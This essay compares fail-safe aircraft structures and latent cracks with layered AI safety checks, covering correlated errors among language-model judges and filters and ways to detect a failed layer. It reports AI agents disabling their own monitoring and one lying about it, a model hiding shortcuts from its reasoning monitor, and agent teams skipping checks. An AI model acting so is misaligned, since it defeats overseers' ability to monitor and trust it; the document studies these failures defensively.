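The experiment covered only one problem, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson had originally concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than an assumption of independent failures predicts, not that it fails. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later added that minor differences in how teams develop their programs would probably do little to reduce shared failures.

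According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), Airbus used separately written programs in its A320, A330 and A340 families, but Boeing decided against them for the 777. They would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophe caused by a software design fault in a system with several versions of the software. They considered this only weak evidence for the method, because nobody could tell whether the same effort spent on one program would have worked as well.

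### Forty-eight programs written by AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test code. They tried 69 combinations of five such systems, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of them produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

On a million random inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The excess is smaller than in 1986, but the two groups of programs differed in size and quality, so the comparison does not show that AI systems have more varied weaknesses than students.

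Many of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages did not prevent this. Ron and colleagues found 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

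Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote within each group. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68 per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of the single programs.

Much of this improvement comes from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all failures. The other programs failed about 173 times on average. Majority voting protected well against the bad program. The other two members of a group could usually outvote it, so no group failed more than 419 times. Voting protected poorly against mistakes that many programs made, because when two members of a group shared the same mistake, the vote chose the wrong answer.

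Eckhardt and Lee showed that adding programs to a majority vote raises the failure rate on any group of inputs where more than half of all programs fail. If each program fails on 60 per cent of such inputs, a majority of three fails on about 65 per cent. Safety checks avoid this problem if any one of them can block a request. Three checks that each miss 60 per cent of a group of equally hard requests would together miss about 22 per cent, but they would also raise more false alarms.

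### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Safety checks increasingly consist of one language model judging another, so it matters whether models share weaknesses in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance.

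Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. If this trend continues, better models will each miss fewer cases, but using one to check another will help less.

Kim and colleagues' percentages measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, not how often both were wrong. Some wrong answers may be likely choices for any model. A safety check has only two possible answers, so two checks that miss the same request necessarily give the same wrong answer. The study is good evidence that models have similar weaknesses, but a developer can't use it to estimate how often two filters will fail together.

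Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured joint errors directly. They write the joint error rate as

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates of the two models, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if there is no association and 1 if they always err together. If two checks each miss 10 per cent and ρ is 0.3, the joint rate is 3.7 per cent instead of 1 per cent. If each misses only 1 per cent, the joint rate is 0.31 per cent, about 30 times what independence predicts. The same correlation therefore does proportionally more harm when the checks are better.

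Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open models whether claims in five datasets were true, and trained probes to judge the same claims from the models' activations. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3 per cent of the false claims when they answered in words, while both probes in a pair accepted 9.1 per cent. This joint error fell almost entirely because the individual probes were more accurate. The part due to correlation fell only from 4.0 to 3.7 percentage points.

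This is a reason not to assume that a probe must have different blind spots because it reads activations instead of text. But the researchers paired probes with probes and written answers with written answers. They did not test a probe alongside an outside classifier, the combination used in Anthropic's cascade. Judging factual claims is also a different task from spotting harmful requests.

Gorbett and colleagues also tested the common advice to combine models from different families. With one type of probe, this lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and joint errors from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, joint errors rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. They conclude that choosing a different family has little value.

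That conclusion may not hold for good safety filters, because the error rates in these tests were high, roughly 20 per cent. By the paper's formula, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts joint errors by 16 per cent when each check misses 20 per cent of cases, and by 27 per cent when each misses 1 per cent. A different family may therefore help a developer more if their filters already work well.

### How many opinions are there in a panel of judges?

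Developers sometimes ask a panel of language models to judge the same answer. Three studies from 2026 estimated how many fully independent judges would provide as much information as the panel.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested judges from seven model families on how one text bears on another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied ten open-weight judges, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for products in online shops.

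| Study | Judges in the panel | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 2.6 |

*SynthAVE* gives the formula

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ. With the measured correlation of 0.36, even a thousand such judges would be worth less than three independent ones.

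The studies disagree about how to improve a panel. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new family helped more than a new prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that neither model family nor prompt style simply explained the shared errors. Two of its judges differed only in the random numbers used in their training, and their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

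They also differ on whether a panel does better than its best judge. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* did better together than any one of them alone, but the panel of nine was not meaningfully better than its best member. The tasks were different, and a panel probably adds less when one judge is much better than the rest.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, show mathematically why adding models eventually stops helping. In their analysis, each model has a hidden score that depends partly on a factor common to all the models, such as the difficulty of the question. As the number of models grows, the lowest possible error rate approaches

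Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where α is the accuracy of each model and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For models with 80 per cent accuracy and a correlation of 0.36, the limit is about 8 per cent, however many models the developer adds.

Adding a less accurate model can therefore be better than adding the most accurate one left. In an example from Turkmen and colleagues, four models from different companies, with an average accuracy of 72 per cent, answered a medical question correctly by majority vote. A group of GPT models averaging 81 per cent got it wrong because most of them made the same error.

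### Which alignment techniques might fail together?

All these experiments compare systems that do the same job. Dung and Mai consider a broader range of techniques for training AI systems to behave safely and ask which conditions could cause each one to fail. Nobody can yet run this comparison as an experiment, because some of the techniques exist only as proposals and some of the conditions have not clearly arisen.

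They examine seven techniques. Two of them, reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback, are already common. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns in a network's activations that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers use the combined result to train a stronger system.

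Dung and Mai then ask whether each technique might fail under seven conditions:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, including any loss of performance.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that are supposed to check one another cooperate against people.
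- **Narrow training:** training on one bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- **Evaluation:** checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** good behaviour in training turns into dangerous behaviour in new situations.

"Yes" in the table means that the technique may fail under that condition.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Narrow training | Evaluation | Generalisation |
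|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
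| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical rows in the table. Human feedback differs from them only on collusion, because people provide the judgements. If the table is right, a developer who combined all three would still be exposed to the same five conditions. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, generalisation, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the weaknesses of the cheap methods, but competing companies may be unwilling to pay for them.

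The table records Dung and Mai's judgements rather than measurements, and they call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Their reasons also vary in strength. Other researchers had already shown that narrow training can cause wider misbehaviour in models trained with human feedback, but nobody had built debate into a leading general-purpose model. In the table, Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they say it may be prone to both.

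Even a perfectly accurate table of this kind could not supply the covariance, because it omits how likely each condition is and how often a technique would fail if the condition arose. Two techniques might both be vulnerable to deception but fail with different models. The analysis also leaves out monitoring, so it does not show how far a trained refusal and an outside filter fail together.

Dung and Mai's practical advice is still sound. They argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with different weaknesses to a more reliable one that shares the weaknesses of existing techniques. Suppose an existing layer misses 10 per cent of harmful cases. If a new layer misses only 5 per cent, but the existing layer misses all of those too, the two together miss 5 per cent. If the new layer instead misses 30 per cent, but independently of the existing layer, the two together miss 3 per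 cent.

### What makes checks less alike?

Engineers have often relied on separate organisations to make checks independent. Ghanem notes that a widely used standard for checking software requires the checkers to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. Two companies can meet all three requirements and still license the same AI model, and both will then have its blind spots.

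Ghanem lists six things that two systems may share: training data, the underlying model, the training procedure and vendor, the surrounding tools and prompts, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Switching vendors changes the training procedure and usually the model, but it often leaves much of the training data the same because companies collect text from the same public sources.

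Training the checks on different data is therefore an obvious thing to try, but there is little direct evidence of how much it helps. When Gorbett and colleagues trained two probes on separate halves of their examples, the correlation between the probes' errors fell by 0.043 for one type of probe and did not fall for the other. Joint errors stayed about the same. This was a limited test, since the underlying models had still learned from overlapping text.

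A bigger change is to use a check that does not learn from examples. A deterministic tool, such as a program that searches code for a known type of flaw, applies fixed rules. A formal proof can establish that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Ghanem argues that such tools do not share a learned model's blind spots for the kinds of fault they cover.

The restriction to certain kinds of fault is serious for AI safety because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful request. Fixed rules are better suited to limiting what an AI agent can do, for example by preventing it from deleting certain files whatever its reasoning. Littlewood and colleagues describe older systems of this kind, in which a separate program keeps the main program's commands within safe limits. A proof can also approve a faulty program if the specification is wrong or unclear. In the experiment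 with coding agents, some programs failed because the specification did not make clear how to measure an angle, and a proof based on the wrong reading would have approved them.

Developers can sometimes get a different result from the same check by changing its input slightly. Littlewood and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers waited for one of the missile-defence programs to fail, altered the input a little and ran the program again. The chance of a second failure ranged from zero to 99 per cent, depending on the fault. Rewording a request and sending it through the same filter again might likewise correct some failures and hardly affect others.

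Human reviewers can provide a different kind of judgement, but only if they form it themselves. Ghanem points out that a reviewer who sees the machine's decision first is no longer independent of it. A developer could avoid this by hiding the classifier's decision until the reviewer has made their own.

### Measuring how alike two checks are

Ghanem proposes a simple measure, the coincident-failure ratio:

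coincident-failure ratio = observed joint failure rate / (failure rate of one × failure rate of the other)

A ratio of 1 means that the two checks fail independently. A higher ratio means that their failures tend to coincide, and a lower ratio means that they fail together less often than independent checks would. The ratio is about 7.2 in the example with shared hard cases and about 0.3 in the example with different hard cases.

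For two safety checks, a developer can get the same number by taking the second check's miss rate on the harmful requests that the first check missed, and dividing it by the second check's miss rate on all harmful requests. In the example with shared hard cases, the second check misses 42.5 per cent of the harmful requests that the first missed and 5.9 per cent of all harmful requests, and 42.5 / 5.9 is again 7.2.

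The ratio is useful for comparing possible partners for an existing check, but it can mislead on its own because its highest possible value depends on the miss rates. Two checks that each miss half of all cases have a ratio of at most 2, even if they always fail together, while two that each miss 1 per cent can reach 100.

The ratio also depends on the mix of requests. Suppose an attacker learns which requests are hard and sends only those. In the earlier example, each check then misses 50 per cent of requests and 25 per cent get past both, so the ratio is exactly 1. The checks now appear independent, but the joint miss rate is ten times higher than before. Developers therefore need to measure both the ratio and the joint miss rate, on attacks as well as on ordinary misuse.

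Both measurements also require test cases whose correct answers are known. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way around this for factual claims, which is to test each claim alongside its opposite. If two models both label "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" as true, they share an error, and no one has to look up the answer to detect it. But the method misses the error if both models label only the false claim as true. Most harmful requests also have no natural opposite to test alongside them.

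When checks are very reliable, the main obstacle to testing their independence is the number of tests required. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 46,000 tests without a failure to show with 99 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If two independent checks each miss one harmful request in 1,000, both would miss the same request one time in a million. By the same calculation, a developer would need about 4.6 million harmful test requests without a joint miss to confirm that rate, and the requests would have to resemble those that real attackers will send.

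## How would anyone know that a load path or a safety layer had already failed?

Testing two safety checks together shows only how they worked on the day of the test. One may stop working a month later, and if the other still catches most harmful requests, the developer may not notice, because redundancy hides the loss of a part. Similarly, an aircraft with a broken structural member can fly and look much as it did before, but have nothing in reserve if another member breaks.

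The danger depends on how long the first failure stays hidden. Suppose a structure has two load paths, and each breaks on average once in 100,000 flights. When one breaks, the other has to carry the whole load and lasts another 10,000 flights on average. If inspectors find any broken path every T flights, a first break goes unnoticed for about T/2 flights. As long as T is well below 10,000, the chance of a complete collapse on any one flight is about

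(2 / 100,000) × (1 / 10,000) × (T / 2)

With an inspection every 1,000 flights, that is one in a million, and inspecting half as often doubles it. Without inspections, the second path only delays the collapse.

Engineers call an undetected failure latent. The FAA (2022) proposed stricter safety assessments for critical aircraft systems, partly to guard against latent failures. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Overhaul Of Airliner Certification* describes the proposal as a response to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A 1977 accident in Zambia had already exposed the problem in aircraft structures.

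### The Boeing 707 at Lusaka

On 14 May 1977, a Boeing 707 freighter of the British airline Dan-Air was approaching Lusaka in good weather. About 25 seconds after the crew selected landing flap, the right half of the tailplane came off. The tailplane is the small wing at the tail, and its downward push keeps the nose from dropping. The aircraft dived into the ground from about 800 feet, killing all six people on board.

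The official *Aircraft Accident Report No. 9/78* (Wilkinson, 1979) traced the loss to a fatigue crack in the rear spar. The spar was the tailplane's main beam and normally carried about 95 per cent of its load, according to the FAA's *Boeing 707-300*. It had three lengthwise metal strips, called chords, with thin webs between them. The top and bottom chords resisted bending, and Boeing had added the centre chord as a reserve in case the top one broke. The centre chord lay halfway up the spar, where bending causes almost no stress, and its attachment pin fitted loosely. Unlike a stringer in a fuselage, it carried no load in normal flight, so fatigue could not weaken it.

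The crack started at a fastener hole in the top chord, 36 cm from the tailplane's attachment to the body, and grew for about 7,200 flights before the chord broke. The aircraft then probably made up to 100 more flights. The cockpit recording of the last flight gives no sign that the crew noticed anything wrong with the controls.

Mechanics had little chance of finding the crack either. Until the chord broke completely, the crack was practically invisible to anyone who did not know exactly where to look, even with a dye that seeps into cracks. Boeing recommended a visual check of the spar every 1,800 flying hours, which was about 480 flights at the length of this aircraft's recent flights. A period of 100 flights therefore had at best about a one-in-five chance of including a check. The last check was 176 landings before the crash, so the chord was probably still in one piece then.

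Boeing had expected the damaged spar to hold until the next check. Its calculation assumed that the centre chord, the lower web and the bottom chord would carry the load by themselves. But the stub of the top chord beside the fuselage was still attached, and it was so stiff that it drew load. In tests after the accident, about 30 per cent of the bending load passed around the break, down into the centre chord and back up into the stub. This pulled the centre chord across its grain, its weakest direction, and started the crack that cut through it.

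The tests also showed how much the position of the break mattered. Boeing first removed the pin at the end of the top chord, which was close to the failure it had analysed when certifying the aircraft. The spar took 67 per cent of the test's gust load without damage. Boeing then refitted the pin and cut the chord where the Dan-Air crack had been. This time the load of a normal approach, only about 60 per cent of the gust load in bending, tore the upper web. The whole spar later broke at a load about a third higher than in a normal approach. A pilot could exceed that load by pulling the nose up sharply.

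Boeing had tested an earlier tailplane with two chords, and cracks appeared only after 240,000 simulated flights. For the 707-300 it built a larger tailplane and added the centre chord. When flight tests showed that the new tailplane twisted too easily, Boeing replaced part of the aluminium top skin with stainless steel. The stiffer skin took more load and passed it into the top chord through the fasteners where the crack later began. Nobody fatigue-tested the new design, because the rules did not require it for fail-safe structure.

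Distorted fasteners near the crack had been a warning sign, and someone had replaced several of them with a weaker type. But mechanics often find worn fasteners, which are usually harmless, so they had no reason to report these to Boeing. After the accident, airlines inspected the 521 aircraft with this type of tailplane and found cracks in 38.

Wilkinson concluded that a structure with one spare member "is only failsafe whilst the primary structure is intact". After the first break it becomes a safe-life structure, and its safety depends on someone finding the break before the spare wears out.

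### Inspections timed by crack growth

Engineers were already looking for an alternative to relying on fail-safe design alone, and according to the FAA, many people regard the Lusaka crash as what finally prompted the change. On 1 December 1978, the agency began to require damage-tolerance evaluations for new designs, with inspections based on the results. The guidance published with the rule, *AC 25.571-1* (1978), already made an exception for parts where this was impractical.

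To time the inspections, engineers need to know how fast a crack grows. A common approximation is

growth per flight = C × Kᵐ

where K is the stress intensity factor, and C and m come from tests on the metal. For aluminium alloys m is often about 3. Because K depends on the stress as well as on the crack's length, a stress 10 per cent higher than expected makes the crack grow about a third faster.

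Engineers calculate how many flights a crack takes to grow from the shortest length inspectors can reliably find to the longest the structure can safely bear. If it takes 9,000 flights, an inspection every 3,000 gives three chances to find the crack. If each inspection has an 80 per cent chance of finding it, all three will miss it 0.8 per cent of the time, provided that their misses are independent.

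The result is accurate only if the calculation includes the right loads. At Lusaka the crack had grown faster than Boeing's analysis predicted. Flight tests after the accident found that the analysis had left out one cause, the shaking of the tailplane when pilots raised the speed brakes after landing. It shook about five times a second, with loads of up to 80 per cent of the highest on a typical flight.

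After the accident, the FAA told airlines to look for cracks with eddy-current testing, which can detect a crack by its effect on electric currents in the metal. It later required repeat inspections every 375 flights. The Dan-Air crack took about 3,500 flights to cross the exposed surface of the chord, long enough for nine such inspections. The method mattered as much as the interval, since nine visual inspections over the same period would probably have found nothing.

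The first inspection needs a date too. In 1998 the FAA began requiring manufacturers to calculate this date for certain structures by assuming that the part left the factory with a small flaw.

Boeing estimates that neighbouring cracks link up 5 to 20 years after they become detectable. An airline that wants three chances to find the cracks would have to inspect every 20 months if they link up in 5 years, but only every 80 months if they take 20 years. If it inspected every 80 months and the cracks grew at the faster rate, they could link up before anyone inspected them.

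### A crack under a plate and a bearing nobody checked

A well-timed inspection will still miss damage that inspectors can't see. On 25 May 2002, China Airlines Flight 611, a Boeing 747, broke up over the Taiwan Strait, killing all 225 people on board. Its tail had scraped a runway in 1980. Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council found that the repairers had covered the scratched skin with a metal plate instead of cutting the damage away. Fatigue cracks grew from the scratches for years, and the plate, which was meant to restore the skin's strength, hid them from outside inspection. Repeating that inspection would not have helped, because the plate would have hidden the cracks from every inspector.

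Sometimes nobody carries out the inspection. In November 2025, an engine came off a UPS MD-11 freighter during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, and the crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. According to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026), Boeing had years earlier recommended a detailed inspection of the engine-mount bearings, but UPS never required it. The bearings are deep inside the mount, and mechanics have to remove the engine to examine them properly.

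UPS answers that Boeing had wrongly said a bearing failure would not endanger the aircraft. Boeing added the new procedure to the maintenance manual but not to the federally approved schedule that would have made it compulsory. Boeing had already received seven reports of flawed bearings when it persuaded the FAA to lengthen the interval between some required inspections from 19,900 flights to 29,260, so that airlines could do more of their major maintenance at once. At hearings in May 2026, Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged that they had not realised a failed bearing could break the parts holding the engine to the wing.

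By July the American investigators had not published their conclusion about the cause. Jeff Guzzetti, a former investigator, told the Associated Press that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance company had all played some part. Each could point to another that had treated the existing inspections as sufficient.

### Should the rules require fail-safe structure?

Damage-tolerance inspections protect the places where engineers expect damage. Supporters of an explicit fail-safe rule also want aircraft to survive damage that nobody expected.

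The FAA's *25.6XX*, an undated set of slides, contains a draft of such a rule. A manufacturer would have to show that the structure could still carry the required loads after any single element failed, or after a crack ran between two features designed to stop it. Engineers would assume this damage regardless of its cause, so the rule would cover a bad repair or an overlooked bearing as well as ordinary fatigue. The slides also list the draft's weaknesses, including vague terms such as "partial failure" and the possibility that some existing structures with a single load path would not comply.

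Working groups spent more than 20 years trying to agree on a rule. One sent the FAA a proposal in 2003, but another group of advisers objected that most large airliners could already survive more damage than the proposal required. They also pointed out that it did not specify how long a damaged aircraft had to stay safe before repair. The FAA put off a decision, then asked a new group to try again in 2015.

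The Airworthiness Assurance Working Group (AAWG, 2017), which helped the new group, lists the manufacturers' six main objections. They argued that the rule would cost money to comply with and make aircraft little safer, and that different regulators would interpret a flexible rule differently. Nobody could agree how the required damage should depend on loads and past experience, or who would write and update the detailed guidance. Nor could they agree how long an aircraft should be able to fly with the damage unrepaired, or whether manufacturers should have to prove that crack-stopping features work in parts machined from one piece of metal.

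The first objection is reasonable for companies that already build fail-safe aircraft, as the large manufacturers say they do. It is weaker for a new, less experienced manufacturer, which could meet the current rules with a less robust design.

Gulfstream argued in 2014 that fail-safe design does not necessarily make an aircraft safer unless someone has shown that the damaged structure will last until inspectors find the damage. Most manufacturers wanted to leave the question of how long it would last to the damage-tolerance rules. The Lusaka crash supports Gulfstream's argument, because Boeing had certified the 707 tailplane that failed there under an explicit fail-safe rule. A new rule that required only calculations of strength after a break could allow the same mistake again.

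In August 2017 the group's 12 voting members considered whether to go on. Six wanted to continue, three wanted to stop for good, and three wanted to wait until the FAA had a better proposal. The manufacturers then met among themselves, and two of them changed their votes.

| Position | Final votes | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for good | 3 | Airbus, Dassault, Gulfstream |
| Stop until the FAA has a proposal that answers the objections | 5 | Boeing, Bombardier, Embraer, Mitsubishi, Textron |
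| Continue | 4 | British Airways, Delta, FedEx, United |

Every manufacturer voted to stop or wait, and every airline voted to continue. Manufacturers would have to pay to prove compliance, while airlines have to deal with an aircraft's weaknesses for decades.

The FAA tried to answer the objections, but most members were still unpersuaded that October. *Recommendation Report to FAA* (Fualdes, Gruber and colleagues, 2018) sets out a compromise that passed by ten votes to two. Future work would cover only structures with a single load path, which manufacturers could use only where several paths were impractical. Delta and British Airways thought the work should also cover structures with several load paths, but accepted the compromise for the sake of agreement.

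The Transport Airplane Metallic and Composite Structures Working Group's *Recommendation Report to FAA* (2021) rejected even that limit as too prescriptive, hard to enforce uniformly and costly without a clear benefit. Beyond the changes already proposed in 2018, it recommended only new guidance. By June 2024 the group had suspended its work indefinitely.

The FAA does not appear to have acted on the recommendations. Its damage tolerance guidance still seems to be the January 2011 version, which the group wanted to change. In June 2026 the agency proposed a broad update of its standards for large aircraft, which the Department of Transportation calls deregulatory. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* lists changes to cabin interiors, emergency exits and engine controls, but none to the rules on structural damage.

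### When an AI safety layer goes quiet

A failed safety layer in an AI system can be as hard to notice as the broken chord at Lusaka. Suppose users send 1,000 harmful requests a month, and two checks each miss 10 per cent of them independently. Together the checks block 990 and let 10 through. If one check stops working, the other blocks 900 and lets 100 through. Harmful answers have risen tenfold, but the developer can count only the blocked requests, which have fallen by just 9 per cent. A month with fewer harmful requests could produce the same drop.

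Separate records for each check would reveal a failure if the failed check normally blocked many requests. They help less with a check that rarely triggers. If a monitor for dangerous actions by AI agents has raised no alarm all year, either the agents have behaved well or the monitor is broken. Similarly, years of normal flying never tested the centre chord of the 707.

Training can also change what a monitor can detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a mistake in one training run. A penalty meant to discourage the model from taking shortcuts also reached its written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 per cent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who counted only the open discussions would have thought the problem had more than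 halved. The penalty had hidden part of the problem, as a plate over a fuselage crack can hide part of the crack. Google gives this result as a reason for not penalising what its models write while reasoning.

An AI agent may also interfere with its monitor directly, whereas a fuselage crack can go unseen but can't switch off the inspector's equipment. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI had described two such cases. Agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied it afterwards. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign", with the agents merely too persistent about finishing their work, but it had no satisfying explanation. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they are enough to rule out asking the agent whether its monitoring still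 works.

Outside reviewers have had trouble establishing how well such layers work. In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on high-stakes misalignment in a report by Anthropic. The report called the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models misbehaving low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to their training and safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also suggested to METR that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

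If METR is right, these models are safe now in the way a damaged aircraft is safe in calm air, so the absence of a disaster is poor evidence that the safety layers work. More capable models will put a heavier load on layers whose strength nobody has measured well.

### Checks that rely on other checks

Unlike filters, people and AI agents can become careless because another check comes after theirs. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each member of a group does less because the others could act.

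*Aligning AI Teams*, a November 2026 study by Srinivasan and colleagues, found that teams of AI agents working on software and consulting tasks acted less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference arose because agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on to others. A developer who added a second agent to review the first might therefore get two weaker checks that both appear to be running.

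Group chats and peer criticism among the agents did not reliably help, but appointing one agent as safety lead did, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team. The study did not test the classifiers around a chatbot, so its results apply mainly to agents and perhaps to human reviewers. They also fit the UPS case, in which four organisations shared responsibility for a bearing and none examined it closely enough. But a single safety lead is also a single load path, so a team that relies on one needs a way to find out if the lead has stopped checking.

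### Four ways to find a failed layer

The most direct method is for the developer to deliberately send test cases through the system, either harmful requests or simulated misbehaviour. A check that normally misses 10 per cent of them has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing three in a row, so three straight misses strongly suggest that it has failed. A gradual decline takes more tests to find. If the miss rate rises from 1 to 2 per cent, a developer needs about 1,200 cases to have a 90 per cent chance of noticing the change while keeping the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent.

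The developer has to record how each check responds to the same planted cases. If it records only whether the whole system blocked them, a working check can hide a failed one, just as it does with real requests. The separate results also provide the data for the coincident-failure ratio. For the problem Google described, the planted cases could be tasks with a known shortcut, with a program inspecting the model's finished work rather than relying on the model's reasoning.

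Planted cases usually resemble attacks that the developer already knows about, so a check can catch every one and still be useless against a new wording. A capable model might also recognise planted cases as tests and behave well only during them.

Planted cases test whether a layer works today. To find out whether the other layers would be enough without it, a developer can switch layers off one at a time in a private copy of the system and measure how many attacks get through. This is the AI equivalent of cutting a chord on a test rig. Six layers would take six tests for single failures and another 15 to cover every pair. Some layers can't simply be switched off. To learn what filtered training data contributes, for example, a developer has to train another model without the filtering.

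The 707 tests show that how a part fails can matter as much as which part fails. A classifier that is off lets everything through. One that flags everything may overwhelm the human reviewers behind it, and one that responds too late may let a harmful answer reach the user. Testing only with the classifier off misses these other two failures, just as testing the tailplane only with its pin removed misses other ways it can fail.

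Both kinds of test go out of date when the model changes. A probe is trained on one network's activations, and after further training of that network the same pattern may mean something else. After Lusaka, Wilkinson recommended that regulators reassess whether old test data still apply whenever a design changes significantly. AI developers have more reason to do this than aircraft manufacturers, because they may change a model several times a year. Rerunning thousands of planted cases also costs far less than breaking another tailplane. The main expense is paying skilled people to look for new attacks on each version.

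These tests don't make anyone repair the faults they find, so developers also need a repair deadline, which they can calculate. In the example with two checks, losing one lets about 90 more harmful requests through each month, or three a day. If the developer will accept at most 30 extra, it has ten days to restore the check. If a single request could cause catastrophic harm, the only acceptable response may be to stop answering requests on that subject at once.

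The ten-day count should start on the day the check failed, not the day someone noticed. If planted cases run only once a week, up to seven of the ten days may have passed before anyone finds the failure. The developer also has to decide in advance who will restrict the model when time runs out, and give that person the authority to do it. Boeing's recommendation to inspect the MD-11's bearings was not binding, so UPS could leave it out of its maintenance programme without breaking any rule.
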